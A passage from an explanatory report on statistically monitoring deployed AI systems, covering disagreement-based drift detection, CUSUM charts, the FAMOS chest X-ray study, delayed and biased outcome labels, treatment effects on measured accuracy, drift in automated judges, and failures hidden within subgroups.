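1. **Train.** The team trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each possible answer, where an ordinary network produces a single set of scores. The average of this distribution gives the base model's answer, which is what users see. Random draws from it give the answers of alternative models.
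2. **Calibrate.** The team draws a batch of m familiar cases that it did not use for training. It compares 5,000 sets of alternative answers with the base model's answers, calculates the share of cases on which each set disagrees, and keeps the largest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which shows how large the maximum disagreement gets when nothing is wrong.
3. **Deploy.** For each new batch of m cases, the team calculates the maximum disagreement in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result lies in, say, the top 10% of the stored values.

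For example, suppose the top 10% of stored values starts at 8% disagreement. If one set of alternative answers differs from the base model on 7 of 50 new scans (14%), the monitor raises an alarm. Because only the last layer varies, the alternatives would normally agree too often to be useful. D3M therefore picks each alternative answer at random according to its probability, and can first make the probabilities more even to get more variety.

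After calibration, the method needs neither labels nor the training data, which helps where privacy rules restrict access to patient records. Detectron, an earlier method that also relies on disagreement, has to keep the training data and retrain models during monitoring.

D3M's mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version with two possible answers, and they assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. Pure concept drift breaks this assumption, and a badly calibrated sensor can too. D3M may still react to a sensor fault if the readings look unfamiliar, but the guarantees no longer apply. The base model also has to be accurate. If it is poor, the alternative models may already disagree with it on familiar cases as much as they would on new ones, and the chance of detecting a real deterioration drops to roughly the false-alarm rate, however many cases the team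 collects.

Nguyen and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, with tests on three public datasets where accuracy is known to fall. One test moves a heart-disease model from hospitals in Cleveland and Hungary to others in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of everyday photographs on which models are slightly less accurate than on the original CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from a hospital whose images were not used in training. The table gives the share of tests in which D3M detected the deterioration, by batch size.

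| Dataset | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 cases, Detectron's detection rates were 82%, 83% and 96%. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease at 50 cases. The averages include only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and the researchers repeated the training until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply the same filter before release, but it might have to train several monitors to get one that passes.

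The researchers also tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model lost little or no accuracy when it was trained on older records and tested on later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the rival methods. To create a harmful shift, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in growing numbers aged over 85. D3M and every other method raised the alarm. This was an easy test, since 0.8% of the younger group died, compared with 7.8% of the older one, so the small number of alarms during the years of harmless change is the more useful finding.

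### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that a hospital should not rely on informal checks or arbitrary cut-offs. They call a monitoring method statistically valid if it has explicit guarantees on its error rates, states its assumptions in advance and gives reproducible results. Besides the tests for changed data and for a drop in performance, they propose a test of whether accuracy is now below a fixed minimum, such as 85%, regardless of what it was before release. Another test marks every labelled decision as right or wrong and checks whether the joint distribution of the patients' features and these marks has changed. This test can detect when errors have shifted from one kind of patient to another, even if average accuracy stays the same.

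Their position paper compares this approach with three alternatives. Continual learning updates the model with each new batch of data, but it needs frequent labels and leaves auditors without a fixed version to examine. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change has occurred and when it happened, but it needs reliable prior assumptions and does not identify which patients or features changed. Conformal methods attach a set of plausible answers to each prediction and can raise an alarm when these sets grow. They assume that the order of the cases carries no information, which is rarely true in a hospital, and they tend to react only after performance has fallen.

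That last criticism partly applies to hypothesis tests too. The tests Dolin and colleagues propose assume that cases within each period are independent, but patients who arrive during the same flu outbreak are not. The paper lists this among its limitations.

When labels are few, a test that detects no fall in accuracy is also weak evidence that accuracy has held up. Suppose a model's accuracy was 90% before release, the team will tolerate a fall of two percentage points, and it has 100 new labels. To conclude at the 5% significance level that accuracy has fallen by more than two points, the team needs to observe a fall of about seven. If the true accuracy is now 85%, the team will observe a fall that large only about a quarter of the time. A hospital should therefore report the size of the fall it could have detected with every "no change" result.

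*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a sequential version of the performance test. It tracks the model's average loss over all time steps so far and raises an alarm when that average rises too far above the level before release. Because the average covers the whole history, it responds slowly to a late fault. If the error rate doubles from 4% to 8% after 100 days, the running average ten days later is still only about 4.4%.

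### Scores, confidence, refusals and requests for help

A team can monitor decisions by counting flags, but the scores behind them contain more information. On scanner B, the update raises every score by half a standard deviation. The average of a day's 50 scores normally scatters by 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations, so the update moves this average by 3.5 times its usual scatter. The number of flags per day goes from 2.5 to 6.3, a rise of only 2.4 times its usual scatter. Counting flags is still useful because they show what changed for patients and staff, and because some commercial products don't give the deployer the raw scores.

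The average score can stay constant while noise spreads out the individual scores, so a team should check the whole distribution, for example with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Average confidence is useful if the model's predicted probabilities have matched observed frequencies in the past, but a broken model can still be very confident.

Some systems can refuse a case, for example because an image is too blurred. If the tool refuses ten of scanner B's 50 scans, the flag rate on the remaining 40 may look normal because the worst images are missing. The refusal rate therefore belongs on the same chart as the flag rate, with both calculated as a share of all scans.

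Requests for help are ambiguous in a similar way. A driverless car that sends more requests to remote staff may have a faulty camera, or it may have encountered more roadworks. A sudden fall in requests after a software update can mean that the car handles more situations on its own, or that it no longer detects the ones it can't handle. Counting requests separately by road type and weather removes some of the ambiguity, but the team still has to review a sample of the recordings.

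### A cumulative sum for scanner B

Judging each day separately wastes information, since five slightly high days in a row are more suspicious than one. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up the evidence. For counts such as flags per day, the usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. Each day the team updates a running total S with the day's count x:

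new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

The reference value k lies between the healthy rate λ₀ and the faulty rate λ₁. A count above k raises the total and a lower one reduces it, but never below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up credit that would hide a later fault. The value of k comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the faulty rate explains a day's count than the healthy one. For Poisson counts its logarithm is x × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). Dividing by ln(λ₁/λ₀) leaves x − k, with

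k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀) = (6.3 − 2.5) / ln(6.3/2.5) ≈ 4.1

Before the update, the total tends to fall by 1.6 a day, so it stays near zero. After the update, it rises by an average of about 2.2 a day (6.3 − 4.1). With an illustrative limit of 8, the alarm comes after about four days. The counts below are invented.

| Day | Flags on scanner B | Change (flags − 4.1) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
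| 2 days before the update | 5 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 day before | 2 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 1st day after | 6 | +1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2nd day after | 5 | +0.9 | 2.8 |
| 3rd day after | 8 | +3.9 | 6.7 |
| 4th day after | 7 | +2.9 | 9.6 (alarm) |

A healthy day can produce five flags, and occasionally eight, but a run of high counts triggers the alarm. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, false alarms at this limit are on average more than four years apart. A rule that triggers an alarm on any single day with ten or more flags would also keep false alarms years apart, but it would take more than nine days on average to detect this fault. Lowering the CUSUM limit to 5 would detect the fault about a day sooner, but it would reduce the guaranteed average time between false alarms to about 100 days.

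This chart detects only increases. If the update had lowered the scores instead, flags would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.8 a day, and the team would need a second chart that adds up shortfalls. That chart would take about nine days to detect the drop with the same protection against false alarms, because a count that starts at 2.5 has little room to fall.

*KAISEN* (2026) tests an auditing tool for clinical risk models on 48 shifts injected into simulated monitoring runs, which checked patients in windows of 1,200. Doubling the alarm limit from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms more than five-fold and reduced detections only from 41 to 38. But the average detection delay grew from about 1,800 patients to 3,400, all of whom a degraded model would have scored before anyone knew. At a limit of six, all 27 false alarms came from one of three simulated cohorts, and seven of the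 eight missed shifts came from another. Different hospitals may therefore need different limits.

The team cannot tell from the chart whether there is a fault or, for example, a new clinic is sending high-risk smokers to scanner B. If the team knows how the patients' risk has changed, it can adjust the chart to account for the change.

### Chest X-rays at two British hospital groups

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used such an adjusted chart, a test of the inputs and a record of how often people agreed with the AI in a study of chest X-rays, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They installed a monitoring platform at two large hospital groups of Britain's National Health Service. "Federated" means that the images stay at each hospital and only summary figures go to a central dashboard. The platform ran two commercial AI products on old X-rays, 898 at one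 site and 564 at the other, so its findings did not affect any patients. Some of the authors are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

The platform turned each input X-ray into an embedding, reduced this to 27 numbers that kept 88% of the variation, and calculated Hotelling's T², which measures how far an image lies from the average image relative to the ordinary scatter in each direction. It marked 78 of the 898 images at the first site as outliers. This count means little, because the researchers set the limit near the 90th percentile of the same images, and that limit would mark a little under 10% of them even if all were perfect.

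The outliers' shared features are more informative. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the outliers had real quality problems. Of 66 such images, 43 had poor positioning, 16 had implants or medical devices and 12 had artefacts, with some in more than one group. However, 66 of the 78 outliers is 85%, not 90%, and Luis and colleagues do not report how common the same problems were among the unmarked images. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how well T² separates good images from bad.

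The researchers monitored the outputs with CUSUM charts adjusted for age and sex. A statistical model estimated the probability p that the AI would report a given finding, such as a calcified aorta, for a patient of that age and sex. One chart looked for a doubling of the odds. It added ln(2/(1 + p)) when the AI reported the finding and subtracted ln(1 + p) when it didn't. If p is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If p is 50%, a positive result adds only 0.29, since it is less surprising. A second chart looked for a halving of the odds.

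Most findings stayed stable. One product began to report diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected, and aortic arch calcification and an unfolded aorta less often. The other reported more mediastinal masses. Neither vendor updated its product during the study. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. Twenty findings with two charts each would give two false alarms on average, so chance could explain some or all of the four signals. These results, like the outliers, cover only the first site, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team tried to extract the second site's data too late.

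Agreement with the AI was the only measure available from both sites. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays each, 18 per session in ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected the AI's output as a whole. A reader who disagreed with a single finding had to reject the whole output, so a product that reports more findings will tend to get less agreement.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
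| Readers | Experienced reporting radiographers, in dedicated sessions | Senior trainee radiologists, alongside clinical duties |
| Agreement per reader and session | 44% to 89% | 56% to 100% |
| Estimated agreement at the start | 72% | 70% |
| Change in log-odds per session | −0.010 (p = 0.72) | +0.074 (p = 0.02) |

At the second site, the fitted trend across four readers rises from about 71% agreement in the first session to 83% in the tenth. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or the readers could have learned when the AI was reliable. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which, because they had no confirmed diagnoses for these images. They also ran a CUSUM for each reader. One reader at the second site moved steadily towards more agreement and another towards less, but nobody at either site crossed the control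 limits, so no change was confirmed in any individual reader.

The study shows that the platform runs inside a hospital network and updates the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after receiving an image. But nobody introduced a known fault or compared the alarms with confirmed errors, so the study doesn't show how often the platform would catch a real problem.

### Six questions about one satellite image

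*Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) uses artificial faults and known answers to test a monitor for a model that reads thermal satellite images. The model estimates how much of each image is water, cloud, ice or snow, land, cloud shadow, or cloud shadow over water. The monitor has to work without labels or human help because a satellite can be out of contact when its sensor degrades. It also has to judge each type of surface separately, because a fault may spoil the estimates of ice and leave those of water usable.

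The attribute reliability monitor sends the model the same request in six different wordings and uses disagreement among the answers, for example on cloud cover, as a warning sign. It calculates the root mean square of the differences between all 15 pairs of answers, measured in standard deviations from the level on clean images. For each surface type, a CUSUM chart adds up this value minus an allowance of 0.25. The alarm limit is about 14.5, which in simulations with clean images gave a false alarm on at least one of the six charts in 5% of runs. If disagreement rises by half a standard deviation and stays there, the total grows by 0.25 per image and reaches the limit after about 58 images.

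Mousist ran the monitor on 135 image patches, first clean and then at five increasing levels of distortion. One experiment added vertical bands like those that unevenly sensitive detectors produce, and the other blurred the images. After an alarm, the system stopped using the model's estimates for that surface. The table gives the average error in percentage points on clean images and at the strongest distortion.

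| Surface | Error with bands | Alarm | Error with blur | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6.03 → 5.64 | No | 6.03 → 9.74 | Yes |
| Clouds | 12.82 → 14.99 | No | 12.82 → 13.41 | Yes |
| Ice and snow | 2.68 → 20.31 | Yes | 2.68 → 2.45 | Yes |
| Land | 18.34 → 25.06 | Yes | 18.34 → 19.85 | Yes |
| Cloud shadow | 4.82 → 6.53 | Yes | 4.82 → 5.32 | Yes |
| Cloud shadow over water | 0.69 → 0.66 | No | 0.69 → 0.70 | No |

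The monitor caught the worst failure, a rise in error from 2.68 to 20.31 points for ice and snow, at the second of the five banding levels. But the error for clouds rose by more than two points under banding without an alarm, while three smaller rises under blur triggered one. Blur also led the system to stop using the estimates for ice and snow, although they had become slightly more accurate. The table covers only the two ends of each experiment, so it does not show whether the alarms came before or after the errors grew.

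The test was small, with 135 overlapping patches from only 15 scenes, and Mousist chose the six wordings by hand for this one model. More wordings would not remove the main weakness, which is that the monitor measures only whether the answers agree. If a distorted image leads the model to give the same wrong cloud cover in all six answers, the measured disagreement is zero.

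## How can outcomes be checked when they are late, partial or changed by the system?

A team has to check the system's decisions against outcomes. This is hard because outcomes may become known long after the decision, or only for some cases, and sometimes the decision changes the outcome.

### Labels that arrive late

At the example hospital, the first diagnoses for scans taken after the update arrive on day 30. By then the tool has scored another 1,500 scans from scanner B. A monthly accuracy figure lags even further because it covers scans that are 30 to 60 days old, or 45 days on average.

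The labels that arrive first can also be misleading. If a biopsy confirms a cancer within a week, but doctors rule one out only after a second scan a month later, then after a week every flag with a known result is correct. To avoid this, a team can group cases by the date of the first scan and wait until nearly all the labels for a group have arrived, but that delays the measurement further.

Cancers that screening misses can take years to be diagnosed. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the result appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography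 screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI support did not make the rate much worse, but it does not establish whether AI support improved it.

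A hospital that relied on late outcome labels might not learn how well its software worked until after the software had changed. In the British audit of mammography machines, some software versions lasted only one or two years.

Payment companies have a similar problem with fraud and often wait 120 days or more to evaluate a model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a common stopgap, confidence-based performance estimation, which calculates expected accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If the flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 40%, the method estimates that 40% of the flags are correct. This works only while the model's probabilities stay calibrated. After the update on scanner B, the method would count a share of the extra flags as extra cancers.

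A monitoring team can do some of this work before release. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulate the process that generates the data, weaken one relationship in it step by step, and record the breaking point at which a classifier's performance falls below a chosen limit. A breaking point of −35% means the classifier tolerates a weakening of up to 35%. The team then knows which changes to watch for while it waits for labels. However, the simulation relies on linear equations and assumes the data contain all the common causes of the variables.

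### Follow-up of flagged cases only

Suppose the tool's 40 daily errors are 37 false alarms and 3 missed cancers. It flags 13 of the day's 16 cancers, so its sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) is 81%. If the hospital investigated only the 50 flagged patients, it would know of only those 13 cancers and would calculate a sensitivity of 100%. If the tool began to miss 6 of the 16 cancers, the hospital would know of only 10 and would still calculate 100%.

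Verification bias arises when a system's output affects which cases have their outcomes checked. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) cites a description of it from 1983. Having radiologists read every scan reduces the bias but does not remove it. Companies learn of some other outcomes only because outsiders record them, as happened with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

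The remedy is a random audit, in which the hospital investigates a random sample of unflagged cases as thoroughly as the flagged ones. The auditors should not know what the system decided. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) supports this advice with a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

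An audit that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If the tool misses a cancer in a share p of unflagged cases, the chance that n random cases contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 random cases contain no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. A single missed cancer would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

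For a rare condition, 1% is a loose limit. The hospital leaves 950 scans unflagged each day, so a 1% miss rate would mean nine or ten missed cancers a day. The true number is three, and at that rate an audit of 300 scans would include no missed cancers 39% of the time, or 15% of the time if the number doubled. The hospital would need 3,000 cases without an error to lower the limit to 0.1%, and a separate audit to set a limit for scanner B.

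The team can learn more from the same effort if it audits more of the scans that the tool nearly flagged. For example, it could check half of the 100 unflagged scans with the highest scores and 1 in 50 of the other 850. Each missed cancer it finds in the first group then counts as 2, and each one in the second counts as 50. The team can't leave out the second group, because a faulty tool may give a very low score to a scan with an obvious tumour.

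### Normal chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Audits matter most when the system works alone. Some AI products can report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist ever seeing it, which is attractive in countries short of radiologists. An estimated 330,000 X-rays in Britain have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). One product, made by Oxipit, has European certification for this use. British rules on medical radiation did not allow it when the article appeared in April 2026, because they required a human to sign the report.

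Once nobody reads the X-rays that the AI calls normal, nobody can override those decisions. The hospital also loses its discrepancy audits, in which it looks for disagreements between radiologists' reports. It could wait for complaints and incident reports, but Nash and colleagues expect these to be insufficient because people rarely report problems with medical devices. They propose that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays. This might also help keep the radiologists' judgement stable, since people who see only abnormal images may gradually change their idea of what is normal.

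Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such systems. The table shows five of them. The last column is calculated from the review's counts, most of which the reviewers reconstructed from published percentages.

| Study population | X-rays called normal | Abnormal ones among them | Sensitivity | Errors per 1,000 "normal" X-rays |
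|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, general population | 315,491 | 290 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 936,252 | 749 | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| India, general population | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 66.7% | 1.0 |
| Netherlands, hospital patients | 885 | 18 | 92.0% | 20 |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 130 | 10 | 99.1% | 77 |

The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, but only 1 in 1,000 of its "normal" reports was wrong because just 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal. In the Danish study, 72% were abnormal, so 77 of every 1,000 "normal" reports were wrong even though the system had 99.1% sensitivity. An audit of unflagged cases measures the share of "normal" reports that are wrong, which on its own gives little information about sensitivity.

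A random audit of 300 X-rays that the Indian system had labelled "normal" would have had a 74% chance of finding no errors. That result would have put the upper limit on the error rate at 1%, which allows for about 10,000 missed cases. The system found 2,022 cases, so its sensitivity could have been as low as 17%. A hospital should therefore base the size of its audit on how common the disease is.

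The evidence in the review by Vasilev and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice. They rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias, and in three they were concerned that researchers had not checked every X-ray against the same standard. Only one large study, led by Vasilev, took place under real working conditions.

### Treatments that prevent the predicted outcome

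Even complete and prompt labels can give a misleading measure of a model's accuracy if people act on its predictions, because preventing a predicted outcome makes a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a model flags 1,000 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate, and 400 of them would do so without treatment, so 40% of the alarms are correct. If doctors treat all 1,000 patients and prevent half of the deteriorations, only 200 patients deteriorate and 20% of the alarms appear correct. A better treatment that prevents 80% of the deteriorations would lower that figure to 8%, even though the model's predictions are the same.

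This is the effect of a confounding intervention, an action prompted by the system that changes the outcome it predicted. (Feng and colleagues prefer "interfering", since the prediction does not strictly confound the relation between treatment and outcome.) Such an intervention can also hide a real fault. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 250 of its 1,000 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors lose confidence in it and stop treating the patients it flags. The share of alarms that are correct has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the share that appear correct to the hospital has risen from 20% to 25%.

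Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used an existing hospital model to test how much treatment could lower a model's measured performance. They took real patient records, let simulated doctors treat some of the flagged patients who had received no treatment, and deleted some of the bad outcomes that followed. They then scored the unchanged model against the altered outcomes. Its AUROC, the chance that a patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who doesn't, fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24. A value below 0.5 means the ranking looks reversed. This can happen because, if treatment saves nearly everyone with a high score, most of the patients who still deteriorate have low scores.

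One solution is to withhold the model's output from a few randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. If the hospital withheld 100 of the 1,000 alerts, and doctors did not treat those patients for other reasons, about 40 would deteriorate. This gives a rough estimate of the true rate, since with 100 patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%. But 20 of those 40 patients would have stayed well with an alert. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the model and its use is the standard of care.

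A hospital could also monitor a surrogate outcome, such as the overall death rate on the wards, instead of the model's accuracy. This doesn't require withholding alerts for any patient, but the death rate is only weakly linked to the model. Deaths may fall because winter has ended, or stay the same because doctors ignore an accurate model or have no effective treatment.

Ansari and colleagues propose a causal adjustment instead. It estimates how many bad outcomes the model has prevented and adds them back:

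true share of correct alerts = observed share + (reduction in the outcome rate due to the model) / (share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients are among 10,000 patients in total, and nobody received the treatment before the model arrived. The treatment lowers the flagged patients' risk from 40% to 20%, which lowers the deterioration rate across all 10,000 by 2 percentage points. Flagged patients are 10% of the total, so the formula gives 20% + 2%/10% = 40%, the correct risk without treatment. If doctors were already using the treatment before the model arrived, the result leaves out the deteriorations that the treatment was already preventing.

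The same correction works for sensitivity. If 100 of the 9,000 unflagged patients deteriorate, the hospital observes 300 deteriorations, of which the model flagged 200, or 67%. With the 200 prevented cases added back, the model flagged 400 of 500, or 80%. The deterioration rate among unflagged patients needs no correction, as long as the model influences treatment only through its alerts.

The researchers tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors. When the model raised the share of treated patients by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which a second innovation, such as a new blood test, also led to more treatment.

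The method needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from ordinary hospital records. Doctors may treat the patients who look sickest in ways the records don't show, which makes the treatment appear less effective than it is. The simulation did not test this because its doctors used only information that the model had. An error in the estimated effect matters less if the model hardly changes the number of treatments. For instance, in an intensive care unit that is always full, the model can only change who gets a bed. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, while many warning systems update their scores every few minutes.

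### Which quantity to monitor

Feng and colleagues ask what a hospital should monitor when treatment affects the outcome. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor either books a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. The paper compares three requirements that a monitor could check:

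- The model's predictions of "return" and "no return" are each correct often enough on average.
- The same holds within each of several groups of patients chosen in advance.
- The model is not overconfident for any group, so a stated risk of 90% does not go with an actual risk of 70%.

Each monitor used a version of the CUSUM chart. In the data, either doctors decided freely and mostly followed the model, or a weighted lottery decided each patient's follow-up. The first two monitors corrected for the uneven treatment by weighting patients' outcomes. If a patient had only a 10% chance of the treatment they received, their outcome counts ten times, because it also represents similar patients who were treated differently. This fails when doctors always follow the model, which is more likely if the model is accurate, because no patients then receive the less likely treatment.

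The researchers simulated a sudden change in the patients' actual risk. They varied its size (10 or 20 percentage points), the patients it affected, and whether it affected those with or without a follow-up appointment, which gave 12 settings. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, but only because the appointments had already lowered the apparent accuracy. In some other settings it was among the slowest.

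Among the monitors that allowed for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. It compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received, so it needs no weights. But the records must include every factor that influences both the doctor's choice of treatment and the outcome. An alarm is also harder to interpret, because the model may have been overconfident in one small group from the start.

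Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment but slowed it down when the change affected those without one. Doctors who decided freely sent more patients home without an appointment, so their data contained more of the affected cases in the second situation. For this example, Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence check on ordinary data a reasonable choice, which would not require random assignment. The result comes from a single simulated model, and they advise other hospitals to run their own simulations. Ansari and colleagues object that these procedures test whether performance has changed but do not estimate by how much.

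### Automated judges in place of labels

Some systems, such as AI scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, produce text with no single correct version. One company's system drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week, far more than clinicians could check. Developers therefore use an automated judge, a second model that grades each note against written criteria. The grades arrive immediately and cover every case, so they seem to solve the problems of late and partial labels.

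But a judge also misses some kinds of error. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs were good at detecting false or altered statements in a note but hardly better than chance at detecting missing facts. A scribe could omit the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the note might still pass. In a study of a system for children's medicine, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

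A high rate of agreement with doctors can conceal such failures. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with the doctors on 95% but catches none of the unsafe notes. The problem gets worse if developers use the grades to choose between versions of the scribe, because they will tend to favor versions whose errors the judge misses. At the example hospital, a judge that looked at scanner B's images would receive the same altered images as the tool.

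The judge can drift too, for instance when its vendor updates the underlying model. If the grades fall, either the scribe has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two using a fixed set of 200 answers that people have rated. After every fifth new answer, the judge grades one of these old answers again. The old answers and their human ratings stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed. One alarm tracks this gap and another tracks the grades of new answers. When both go off, the method attributes the change to the judge, unless the gap alarm went off more than 300 answers after the new-answer alarm.

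Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, with 1,200 items per run and a change after item 300. In one test, a newer, more lenient model became the judge, which raised most grades by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected this in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries, typically after about 500 items. In another test, the judge received stricter instructions and its grades fell. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in all 120 with summaries.

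The method did much worse with only 50 old answers, regraded after every twentieth new one. In a test with an artificially harsh judge, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, although only the judge had changed. The check has to react at least about as fast as the alarm it is meant to explain. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new grade, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method.

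Old answers can't show how well the judge grades new kinds of cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians also review a random sample of new cases without seeing the judge's grades, and that a CUSUM chart track how often the clinicians and the judge disagree. In the scribe example, the judge's grades might stay steady while clinicians find more and more notes that lack the advice about chest pain. Nobody has yet tested the article's proposals as a whole.

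## How do averages hide a failure in one subgroup?

Even when labels are complete, prompt and correct, a single error rate for all cases can hide a serious fault in some of them. Suppose the tool's error rate on scanner B rises from 4% to 12% after the update. Scanner B produces 50 of the 1,000 scans each day, so its daily errors rise from 2 to 6. Total daily errors rise only from 40 to 44, and the overall error rate rises from 4.0% to 4.4%.

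Error rates also vary by chance, and a common rule is to investigate a change once it reaches three standard errors. For an error rate near 4%, the standard error with n labelled cases is √(0.04 × 0.96 / n). A change of 0.4 percentage points equals three standard errors when

n = 9 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.004² = 21,600

The hospital takes about 22 days to scan that many patients and then waits another 30 days for the last diagnoses. For scanner B alone, the change is 8 percentage points, so the same formula gives only 54 cases. About 100 is safer, because the formula is rough for so few cases. An alarm set at ten errors in 100 scans would go off 77% of the time for the faulty scanner and 0.7% of the time for a healthy one. Scanner B produces 100 scans in two days, so the hospital could learn of the fault about 20 days sooner, which would spare patients about 80 wrong results.

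If a subgroup makes up a share m of all cases and its error rate changes by δ, the average changes by m × δ. Detecting the change from the average then takes 1/m times as long as detecting it from the subgroup's own rate. That is 20 times as long for scanner B and 100 times as long for a subgroup with 1% of the cases. Fewer errors elsewhere can also hide the change completely. If the tool made four fewer errors a day on the other scanners, the overall rate would stay at 4.0%.

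### Devices, sites, weather and road scenes

Devices are often the easiest subgroups to monitor, because the image headers already identify them. They are worth separating, since in Blum and colleagues' Swiss comparison the program missed far more cancers on one make of mammography machine than on the others. *PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, asks researchers to report each scanner's make, model and software version. It also asks for evidence that a model has not learned irrelevant features, such as the machine's vendor. If a specialist heart clinic owns one brand of scanner, a model can look accurate by linking that brand with heart disease. Testing the model only on images from that brand shows how accurate it is without this shortcut.

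Differences between sites are harder to interpret because sites differ in patients, equipment and staff. If scanner B serves the emergency department, its error rate may always have been higher than the others'. Comparing scanner B's error rate with its own past rate avoids much of this problem, as long as its patients have stayed similar.

A driverless car's average violation rate can fall while its driving gets worse, because the mix of road conditions changes with the season. Suppose a car commits 1 traffic violation per 1,000 km on dry roads and 5 in rain, and rain makes up 20% of the distance. The average is 1.8. A software update then doubles the rate in rain to 10, while a dry summer cuts the share of rain to 5%. The average falls to 1.45, although the car drives worse in rain and no better on dry roads. The team can detect the problem by applying the old 20% share of rain to the new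 rates, which raises the average to 2.8.

Weather records should come from outside the car where possible. A dirty lens may make the car both drive worse and misclassify the weather, so violations in rain would be counted in the wrong group. Some road scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic, are too rare for a rate per kilometre to be very useful. For these, the team can calculate the share of encounters that went wrong.

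### The price of splitting

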